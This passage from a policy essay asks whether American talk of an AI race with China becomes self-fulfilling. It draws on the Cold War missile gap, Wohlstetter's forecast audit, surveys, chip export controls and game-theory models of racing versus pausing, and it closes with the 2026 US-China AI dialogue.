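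| China notices and responds | Chinese decisions answer American words, and not just American actions | Good for noticing, weak for responding |
| The response seems to prove the talk right | Americans cite China's response as evidence of a race | Moderate, but what they cite may not be a response to talk |

Even if every link holds, the effect might be small. Suppose 10 extra units of race talk raise the perceived threat by 5 units, which in turn changes policy by 2, China's response by 1 and later race talk by 0.5. One trip round the chain then returns 5% of the original talk, and repeated trips add about 5.3% in total. If each link instead passed on 80% of the effect, one trip would return 41% and repeated trips would add about 69%. As in Richardson's model, the process runs away only if each trip returns more than it started with.

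### The missile gap

The best-known case of exaggerated race talk began in 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Late that year the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 100 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by 1960, and the US Air Force expected 500. By early 1960 the CIA had cut its forecast for the end of that year to 36. The Soviet Union had deployed two, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The United States had its first working ICBM four months before the Soviet Union did and never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap.

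Several people gained from the mistake. John F. Kennedy, then running for president, told television viewers in October 1960 that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. The Air Force, which consistently made the highest forecasts, had an institutional interest in a large Soviet threat. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories made missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the real number mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

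The estimates were also easy to misread because, until January 1960, American officials published the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build, which politicians could mistake for the number it would build.

Talk of a missile gap made the Soviet Union look more dangerous than it was, which supports the first link. Many critics of American defence policy went further and argued that officials always overestimated Soviet plans and built against the exaggerated threat, which forced Moscow to build more.

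### Wohlstetter's test of the forecasts

The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested that lesson in 1974. He found 51 long-term forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers in the defence secretary's annual statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972, and compared each with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the forecast date. Wohlstetter explains in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* that these statements suited the test because the secretary gave precise ranges and used them to justify American programmes. The secretary had also assured Congress that the top of each range was above the highest intelligence estimate.

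| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Midpoint above the real number | Average midpoint as a share of the real number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

The midpoint was too high in only two of the 51 forecasts, and even the top of the range was too low in 42. The errors look larger when Wohlstetter leaves out missiles that the Soviet Union had already built or started building by the time of each forecast. The further increase in ICBMs was on average three times the midpoint forecast, and the increase in submarine-launched missiles was about twice it.

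Wohlstetter suggests that officials overcorrected after the embarrassment of the missile gap. Many also assumed that the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles to destroy a few American cities, because they thought about deterrence that way themselves. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, saw no sign that the Soviet Union wanted a force as large as America's. In the year to October 1967, the number of Soviet ICBM launchers rose from 340 to 720.

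The 51 forecasts are not all independent. All 11 ICBM forecasts, for example, concern the same build-up, so a single surprise could make most of them wrong. But the 51 forecasts are enough to refute the claim that American officials always overestimated.

Wohlstetter's second argument matters more for the chain. He argued that an overestimate need not lead to a bigger build-up, because a government may decide that matching a very large threat is not worth the cost. McNamara argued against a large missile defence for American cities on the grounds that the Soviet Union could add enough missiles to overcome it. An underestimate, by contrast, can lead to more spending. *Rivals, But No "Race"* describes how the United States spent heavily on air defences in the 1950s after influential studies assumed that the defences would not face Soviet ICBMs until the late 1960s. A more accurate forecast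 might have made the defences look futile.

The second link can therefore lead to more racing or less. An American official who believes China is about to overtake the United States might want to spend more, but might also give up on the contest or look for an agreement. Wohlstetter adds that if every budget change, even a cut, counts as a reaction, the theory of action and reaction becomes true by definition.

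Paul C. Warnke, a former defence official, replied in 1975 with the article "Apes on a Treadmill". His grandson Paul S. Warnke (2019) recounts the exchange in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*. The elder Warnke did not dispute the figures, but he thought the pursuit of nuclear superiority was senseless and that each country was copying the other's decisions, a pattern he called "monkey see, monkey do". When the Soviet Union moved towards missile defences in the mid-1960s, the United States built its own and put several warheads on each missile to get past the Soviet defences. The Soviet Union then began to do the same.

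Wohlstetter and Warnke could both be right, because two countries can copy each other's weapon designs without an upward spiral in spending. Wohlstetter counted weapons and budgets, while Warnke looked at which kinds of weapons each side chose. But Warnke's examples show a rival responding to deployed weapons, so they offer weaker support for the idea that talk alone can start a race.

### Forecasts of China's progress in AI

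Wohlstetter's method needs forecasts with a date and a number. Forecasts about Chinese AI seldom have both, but a few are specific enough to check.

The AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* records a November 2017 speech in which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. He did not say whether he meant the best models or patents. His forecast for 2025 overestimated China's models, since the best American ones were still ahead, but it was about right for patents, in which China leads the world.

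Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2026, Transformer still found no concerted move by the Chinese government to pool the country's compute, which a state project on that scale would need.

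Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, warned a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. As with Schmidt, whether he was right depends on what he was counting. He had the ratio backwards for private investment, but the available totals for state funding suggest that China's lead may have been even larger than he said.

Others underestimated China. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, predicted that Chinese language models were unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT" because of censorship, as ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports. DeepSeek's R1 later came close to the best American models.

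These four claims include errors in both directions, but tallying them would tell us little because people remember and repeat the most striking predictions. Wohlstetter avoided this by taking every long-term forecast from a single series of documents. A researcher could do the same with the annual reports of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, listing every dated prediction about Chinese AI before checking any of them.

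Americans now seem to overestimate China's AI, at least its models. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, they were three times as likely to call China more advanced in AI as to say the same of the United States, though many were unsure. Race talk might have caused this, but so might news of good Chinese models.

Alarm can also follow an underestimate of a rival. Wohlstetter points out that American analysts had expected the first Soviet ICBM test to come later than it did, and Sputnik exposed a similar error publicly. After R1 came out, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". In both cases a rival achieved more than Americans had expected, so the alarm did not depend on earlier exaggeration.

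### Who promotes the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher, makes the fullest case that Americans created the race story. He means a strong version, in which China is racing the United States to superintelligence and the winner gains lasting dominance. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he concludes that this account has been constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". He calls it a dangerous fiction that could become self-fulfilling.

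The strong version of the race argument assumes that AI will speed up AI research and that the leader can then keep its advantage indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that such a point might come, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, but he disputes that China is already racing towards it.

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues published a follow-up, *When the Chips Are Down*, which describes technology companies and investors as power brokers in the supposed race. One co-author set out much of the argument in Transformer. When the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In its advice on the 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal,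 including one to loosen copyright rules for training data. A campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

The AI Now Institute's timeline from 2017 to 2023 contains many similar cases. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior Facebook executive, answered calls to break up large technology companies by saying that China would not break up its own. In September 2021, 12 former security officials warned in a letter that antitrust law would help China. A week later, reporters revealed the officials' ties to big technology companies. By April 2023 a senator and a Palantir executive were using the same argument against a pause in AI development.

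The timeline is good evidence that people used the race story to resist regulation. It can't show how often the argument worked, because it lists examples of the claim but not the cases where lawmakers ignored it. A more systematic study, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), examined Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 and found that industry witnesses frequently appealed to national rivalry. Some instead cited China as an example of state control that American regulators should avoid copying. Such a witness might persuade a senator to regulate less without making China seem more dangerous.

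Companies also use race talk to sell. In February 2025 Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told Wall Street analysts, "We are in an AI arms race" (Povolny 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*). Palantir supplies AI to armed forces, so investors could take the remark as a forecast of demand for its products.

### Whether race talk changes minds

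The best way to test the first link is an experiment that randomly assigns some people to read race talk and others not to. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, came close with a survey of Americans. They randomly assigned respondents to read one of three short articles or none. The first article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The second, quoting Elon Musk, warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third paired the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for everyone's good.

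The article about staying ahead of China barely changed opinions. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Talk of an arms race can therefore make people less willing to race if the speaker stresses the danger.

Everyone in the experiment, including those who read no article, first learned that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment compared different messages about a race, so it can't show how people would have answered if they hadn't heard of one.

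The experiment may also have missed small effects. Another experiment in the same survey had 2,000 respondents, according to the center's *Appendix C*. If a similar number took part in this one and were split evenly, each group had about 500 people. The experiment would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations between two groups, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Reading one short article is also a poor test of how years of speeches and headlines affect people.

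In a more recent pilot study, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 participants read about a national conflict driven by AI. Afterward, their estimate of the chance that the United States and China would at some point both pause AI development rose from 13% to 19%. Their estimate for a jointly monitored research project rose from 13% to 20%. With so few participants this is very weak evidence, but it again suggests that a frightening story can make cooperation seem more likely.

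Opinion polls suggest that many voters don't accept the conclusion politicians draw from the race. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters in which a majority preferred stricter regulation of AI, even when the question presented it as possibly giving up the American lead. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% of adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats.

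RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people who know more about AI also care more about leading in it, even after controlling for sex, education and age. They may have heard more race talk, or they may think that AI matters more. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, finds that people who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support its military use, contrary to its authors' expectations. That fits the idea that fear leads to arming, but the study did not vary what people heard, so it cannot show whether race talk increased their support.

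A better experiment would give two groups the same facts about American and Chinese AI but describe the situation as a race to only one group. It would need almost 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in support for a policy that half the public favours. Ideally, it would also include congressional staff and officials, who have far more influence over chip controls than the public does.

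### From argument to policy

The best evidence for the second link concerns the October 2022 chip controls. In 2021 the national commission chaired by Schmidt recommended tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, and the 2022 controls covered the same kind of equipment. Transformer, citing a WIRED report, traces much of the work on the controls to a few people, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. Congress also took up some of the commission's ideas, and the Advancing American AI Act cites the commission's recommendations.

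This shows that people who saw AI as a decisive contest with China helped write the policy, but not that the government would have acted differently without them. Officials also had evidence that the Chinese military was using American chips, and relations with China had been getting worse for years.

Race talk is a poor guide to which policy a government will choose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for tighter chip controls to keep China from building powerful AI first, while Nvidia has argued for looser ones so that America can win by selling its technology to the world. The Biden and Trump administrations likewise used competition with China to justify opposite decisions on chip sales, so something other than race talk must explain the difference.

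Race talk may have more influence on regulation and public funding, where the people who use it mostly want the same things. Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the remark and argues that the arms race narrative limits what regulators attempt at home and weakens international agreements. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the narrative a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government support.

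Researchers could measure this influence by looking at what companies asked for before they began to mention China. If a company asked for the same permits, subsidies and exemptions years earlier for other reasons, it is probably using China as a new argument for an old request. The request may still have become more likely to succeed.

### Whether China responds to American words

Chinese commentators notice American race talk. In August 2026, China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) complained about unsupported American claims that Beijing was behind local opposition to data centres. The same month, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), on the Chinese news site Guancha, described alarm in American political and technology circles as close to panic. An editorial in the journal Beijing Cultural Review, translated in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs.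 Socialist Open-Source AI?*, discussed how Western misjudgement of Chinese AI had distorted global competition.

These writers mostly point to American actions when they explain what China faces. Guancha's examples are the restrictions on Huawei, the Biden administration's limits on technology exports and a possible ban on Chinese models. A Fudan University text on distillation describes American accusations against Chinese companies turning into policy, and cites a Reuters report that the State Department had told its diplomats to raise the issue around the world. In that case talk led to government action, which is what worried the writer.

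Chinese state media followed the same pattern after DeepSeek released R1. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek. Articles on the website of Xinhua, China's state news agency, presented the chip controls as an attempt to strangle Chinese industry and argued that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate for themselves. These articles thus gave the controls as a reason for China to build more.

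The closest evidence of China responding to American words alone is an anecdote. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the American AI Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening claim about a race for global dominance and said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one unnamed person's view, and it concerns safety more than spending. But it describes a plausible way for American words to affect Chinese policy, by weakening those in China who want restraint.

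Researchers could learn more from periods when American words and actions conflicted. In July 2025, for example, the United States declared a race for dominance but allowed H20 sales to China again, and China reacted warily to the chips. Howard Lutnick's remark about keeping Chinese developers "addicted" may have contributed, but the earlier ban on the same chip had also given Chinese officials reason for caution.

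China's overall plans show little sign of a response to American talk about AGI. The government's AI Plus policy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that AI Plus closely matches how Chinese leaders saw the technology six years earlier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may yet feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, but this warning is a forecast about the third link rather than evidence for it.

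### When the response becomes proof

Liu and Widder describe the last link as a cycle. People use claims about a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, and later point to these as proof that the race exists. DeepSeek trained R1 on the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. R1's success gave each side a reason to continue what it was already doing. A congressional committee took it as a sign that the controls were leaking and needed tightening. Xinhua's website took it as a sign that the controls had failed and that China should rely on itself.

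R1's efficiency could also have weakened the case for building ever larger data centres, but American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made faster construction more urgent. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that President Trump had been right to cancel the Biden administration's order on AI.

So Americans do use Chinese successes as evidence of a race. But the prophecy fulfilled itself only if American race talk helped cause those successes. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek built R1 because of anything Americans said. The chip controls may have pushed the company towards more efficient methods, but that would again be an effect of actions rather than talk.

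### The case that talk follows real rivalry

Race talk may result mainly from the rivalry. By Transformer's own account, American fears of losing an AI race emerged in 2017, after China published its plan to lead the world in AI. The heads of several Chinese companies, including the developer Zhipu, have also said they are pursuing AGI. Americans who took these statements seriously would have had good reason to talk about competition even without encouragement from lobbyists.

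New technology could also increase both race talk and spending. ChatGPT and R1 each gave politicians something to worry about and companies a reason to invest. A researcher who found more race talk in the months before a spending increase would still have to show that the talk raised spending beyond what the new model alone would have.

People who profit from a claim can still be right. The Air Force stood to gain from a large Soviet threat in the late 1950s and badly overestimated it, but in the 1960s the Pentagon still stood to gain and its forecasts were too low. Wohlstetter describes how commentators dismissed warnings about Soviet missiles as the Pentagon's annual scare tactics while the missiles were being built. Similarly, in 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China in AI, then started a fund that invests in chips, data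 centres and energy companies. He was right about the scale of the coming investment, although American companies mostly give commercial reasons for it.

People who play down the race can have interests too. Nvidia earns money from Chinese customers, and Chinese state media have a reason to blame tension on Washington. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for some of the research groups it describes as shaping the Biden administration's China policy.

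If race talk produces racing, it has done so slowly, which counts against the strongest version of the self-fulfilling claim. Americans had been warning of a race for eight years when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) wrote *Against racing to AGI*. They found that the rhetoric had shifted towards a race to AGI, but did not think the two countries were in one yet.

The evidence better fits a weaker version of the claim that race talk produces racing. Race talk helped win support for some American policies, most clearly the chip controls, and China responded to those policies by putting more effort into its own chips. On this view, American race talk matters when it leads to action, and the rivalry would probably have existed without the talk, though perhaps in a milder form.

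## What each result would mean for safety agreements

Officials who want to slow AI development need to know whose restraint would lead others to slow down. A deal between Washington and Beijing would help most if the two countries are reacting to each other, and much less if American companies are mainly trying to beat one another. The six possible explanations for the growth in AI spending therefore call for different rules, agreed to by different parties.

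### Whose restraint would slow whom

If each country reacts to the other, restraint by one slows both, and joint restraint achieves more than either could alone. In the earlier Richardson example, a cut in A's own push to arm took A from 20 units of arms to 12 and B from 20 to 16. If both make that cut under an agreement, both settle at 8, because each also faces a less threatening rival. Cheating by one side would soon raise both build-ups again, so an agreement would slow both countries a lot only if each could check on the other.

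If the United States reacts to China but China does not react to the United States, the United States can slow down at less risk than its officials may think, because a pause would not make China speed up. But China would not slow down either, so it would gradually close the gap. Offering to slow down would also gain American negotiators little, so they would have to offer something else, such as access to advanced processors.

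If a common cause drives AI growth in both countries, restraint by one would not lead the other to slow down, so each would need its own reasons to accept limits. A rule aimed at the cause could still slow both. For example, if the growth comes from a better supply of chips, limits on chip production would affect buyers in both countries.

A government has the most freedom to act alone if rivalry among domestic firms drives the build-up, the explanation that best fits the American spending figures. A company that slows down by itself may lose customers, but a national rule that binds all its competitors removes that danger, so Congress would not have to wait for China. If domestic interests drive the build-up, the government can also respond at home, for example by changing the subsidies and contracts that reward it.

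Under diffusion, slowing the leader also slows the follower. Suppose the leader makes one big advance a year and the follower copies each one seven months later. If the leader slows to one advance every two years, the follower does too, and the leader stays seven months ahead until the follower starts making advances of its own.

If the American lead has discouraged China, the United States would do better to get Chinese limits agreed before slowing down.

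Sharing safety research makes sense whichever explanation is right. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall and two colleagues point out that no state gains if a rival loses control of superintelligent AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon harder. A government could publish methods for controlling AI for the same reason, though it would have to hold back any that also made the models more capable.

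### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Even if both countries would be better off going slowly, each may be tempted to speed up. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), sets out the conditions under which they would do so. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to safety. They choose once, without knowing the other's choice, and exactly one of them develops AGI first. If either accelerates, both suffer the same harm, which represents catastrophes such as losing control of the AI.

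Suppose coming first is worth 10 and second is worth 2. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to come first, but a country that accelerates alone comes first three times out of four. If the shared cost is 1, the average payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff listed first.

| | China goes slowly | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **United States goes slowly** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
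| **United States accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

These payoffs form a *prisoner's dilemma*. Whatever China does, the United States does better by accelerating. It gets 7 instead of 6 if China goes slowly, and 5 instead of 3 if China accelerates. China is in the same position, so both accelerate and get 5, although each would have got 6 if both had gone slowly.

Now suppose that the risk of losing control of AI raises the shared cost to 3, and nothing else changes.

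| | China goes slowly | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **United States goes slowly** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **United States accelerates** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

The United States now does best to go slowly if China does, but it still does best to accelerate if China accelerates. The situation is stable whether both go slowly or both race. This is a *stag hunt*, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each may go after a hare instead if he doubts that the other will cooperate.

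The switch happens when the shared cost exceeds what a country gains by accelerating alone. In the notation of Abraham and colleagues, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game, the wider family to which the stag hunt belongs, if *c* is larger. *A* and *B* are the values of coming first and second, *c* is the shared cost, and *x* is the chance that a slow country still beats an accelerating one. In the example, the left side is 0.25 × 8, or 2.

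Cooperation also needs less trust when the shared harm is greater. With a harm of 3, the United States should go slowly only if it is at least two-thirds sure that China will do the same. With a harm of 6, one-third is enough. In general, the required confidence is the gain from accelerating alone divided by the shared harm.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country accelerates whatever the other does, so a researcher would find no reaction to the rival's pace, while in a stag hunt, each does best to match the other, so a researcher would find a strong reaction. Evidence of mutual reaction would be good news for negotiators, because it would suggest that each side might answer restraint with restraint. The refrain "if we slow down, China won't" describes either a prisoner's dilemma or a China that is building for its own reasons. A reaction coefficient of zero would be consistent with either.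 The difference matters because two countries in a prisoner's dilemma would both gain from a binding agreement, while a country building for commercial reasons might see no point in one.

RAND's model may overstate the incentive to race because it assumes that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work could change. If a second country added more than 2 to the shared cost in the example, the United States would do better to go slowly even while China accelerated. Copying would also weaken the incentive to accelerate. If coming second were worth 8 instead of 2, because the loser could soon use the winner's methods, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 2 to 0.5, and a shared cost of 1 would be enough to make the game a stag hunt.

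The model also assumes that both governments see the same risks. If either one is sceptical, both keep racing. For example, if China puts the shared cost at 3 but the United States puts it at 1, the United States accelerates whatever China does, and China, expecting this, accelerates too.

In a longer version of the game, the countries choose again in every round and earn something from ordinary AI until AGI arrives, so each can threaten to race permanently if the other breaks the agreement. This threat deters cheating if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both countries earn more per round at a slow pace than in a race. As AGI gets closer, the prize for coming first matters more relative to the threat, so an agreement is easier to sustain early on. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that risks that build up over time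 could create conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the US and China already face a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The usual case for racing is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They reply that, if so, a race would also raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy, so a state that puts its survival first should prefer cooperation. Their conclusion follows only for leaders who accept that these risks are large. A leader who expects to control the AI could agree with them about its military value and still want to race.

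### How dangerous racing has to look

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much rivals would reduce safety precautions to win a race. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses how careful to be, from no precautions to complete safety. Its score is its ability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. *Enmity* measures how much a team minds losing. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

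The table shows the chance of an AI disaster under their formulas when the range of ability is as wide as the range of care.

| | No team knows anyone's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk in every column. Adding teams raises the risk here, though it can sometimes lower it when ability matters much more than care. Surprisingly, letting teams know how they compare can also raise the risk, because teams that know they are nearly level have the most to gain from neglecting safety.

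Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first team to finish takes the whole prize and that an AI disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops the second assumption, so the harm from losing control can be many times the value of winning. In its model, two states choose between racing to superintelligence, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing, which carries none.

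Their formulas give two thresholds for how bad losing control is relative to how good winning is. When the two states are level, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, the thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. More uncertainty about the technology lowers the thresholds, to about 0.8 and 2.2 in another case, because cutting corners then does less to secure a win.

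When one state is ahead, the two states should pause at different costs. If the leader is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it should pause once the cost passes 1.4, even if its rival races. The follower should join the pause only above 3.6. At a cost of 2, the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". A leader that wants a joint pause may therefore have to convince the follower that the danger is greater than the follower thinks, or offer it something in return.

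The model supports a moratorium less directly than the paper's title suggests. In the model, a state that "pauses" still has a chance of building superintelligence, and does so without risk, so pausing is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban. Roussel and colleagues also argue that leaders increasingly see the danger, citing open letters, polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. More recent American policy, such as Hegseth's instruction to put speed first in military AI, fits poorly with this evidence. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence.

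### Why hidden models make restraint harder

If each side chooses only once between racing and pausing, neither can respond to what the other does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a company at full speed. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. *Racing* means developing at full speed throughout, and *pacing* means staying level with safety research once the companies have reached it.

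Suppose that the risk is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Each company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, and *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. Then

- if λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not;
- if λ lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both are stable;
- if λ > (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

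With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At nine-tenths of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A risk of 0.3 would therefore lead to racing in the slower case and pacing in the faster one. In this model, better safety research reduces accidents and also reduces what each side gives up by holding back.

In the middle range, both companies prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing at once. This small loss is enough to make it race. In this range, a response from the rival sustains pacing, such as a threat to race if the other company stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh study companies trying to maximise profits, though they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, cooperation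 would depend on each country reacting to the other, which can also drive an arms race.

Hidden internal models weaken that threat. If rivals can see a company's progress only when it deploys a model, it can race in secret and build a lead before they respond. When the risk is very high, pacing holds however long this delay is, and when the risk is very low, it fails even without a delay. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing holds only if the delay is short enough. With the values above (a discount rate of 3 and safety research at half speed), the longest tolerable delay is about 0.6 units of time when the risk is 0.9, but only 0.2 when it is 0.7. The units are arbitrary, but the comparison shows that companies need to watch each other more closely when they see less danger.

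Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay. This seems to contradict the warning from Armstrong and colleagues about information only because the two models concern different uses of it. Teams in the 2013 model learn who is close behind and have no later chance to respond, while those in the 2026 model learn whether a rival has broken away and can respond. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites an intermediate result from earlier work by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which found that publishing capabilities reduces risk except in a very hostile race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

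Inspectors for a US-China agreement might therefore do better to report whether each side has kept to its limits than exactly how capable its best model is. Large data centres are fairly easy to detect by satellite, as happened at Horinger, but the images can't show what a company is training there.

### The argument for keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called for a huge American AI build-out, uses the risk of losing control as an argument for racing. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. He argued that a country with no lead would have to choose between safety and defeat. If the United States were ahead, it could use part of its lead for safety work when AI became dangerous, and could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

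A model by Jensen and colleagues gives this argument some theoretical support. In it, competitors divide computing power between performance and safety. If one gets cheap enough computing power, the others can no longer compete, and it can make its system as safe as it likes. The probability of disaster can then fall almost to zero. But a small advantage often makes disaster more likely, because the competitors stay close and the one with the advantage spends much of its extra computing power on performance. The American lead of about seven months in AI models may be small enough to have this effect, although the lead in computing power is larger.

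Rendall and his colleagues doubt that the plan would work. It assumes that the United States could approach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then either intimidate China into accepting its rules or disarm it with acceptable losses. It also assumes an American government would use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the current one would. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power in the United States. These objections apply to the strategy as a whole, but they do not show that extra time would be useless to a government that wanted to use it for safety.

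Whether racing extends the American lead depends on how China reacts. Suppose American developers would reach a dangerous level of AI in three years and Chinese developers seven months later, and that racing would get the Americans there a year earlier. If China keeps to its own pace, the lead grows from seven months to 19. If China speeds up by the same amount, the lead is still seven months and everybody has a year less to prepare. If China mostly copies American advances, racing also gets China there sooner. The case for racing to extend the lead is therefore strongest when China does not speed up in response, which would mean the two countries are not in an arms race.

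Even when China does not react, the extra 12 months do not add time overall, because Chinese developers still reach the dangerous level on the same date. Racing only lets Americans spend more of the time before then working with very capable models and less working with weaker ones. That could be a good trade if safety research needs the dangerous models themselves, but a bad one if most of the work can start earlier. To gain time overall, the United States would have to delay China, which is one purpose of export controls, or agree with China to slow down.

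### What the talks between the two governments assume

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump discussed AI during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. They agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

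None of these steps limits how fast either country builds, so they are useful no matter which country, if either, is reacting to the other. If an AI system caused an accident that looked like an attack, an incident channel would help even if both countries were building for purely commercial reasons. Regular talks could also help the two governments reach the shared view of the risks that RAND's model assumes. They did not seem to have one in September, when, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs.

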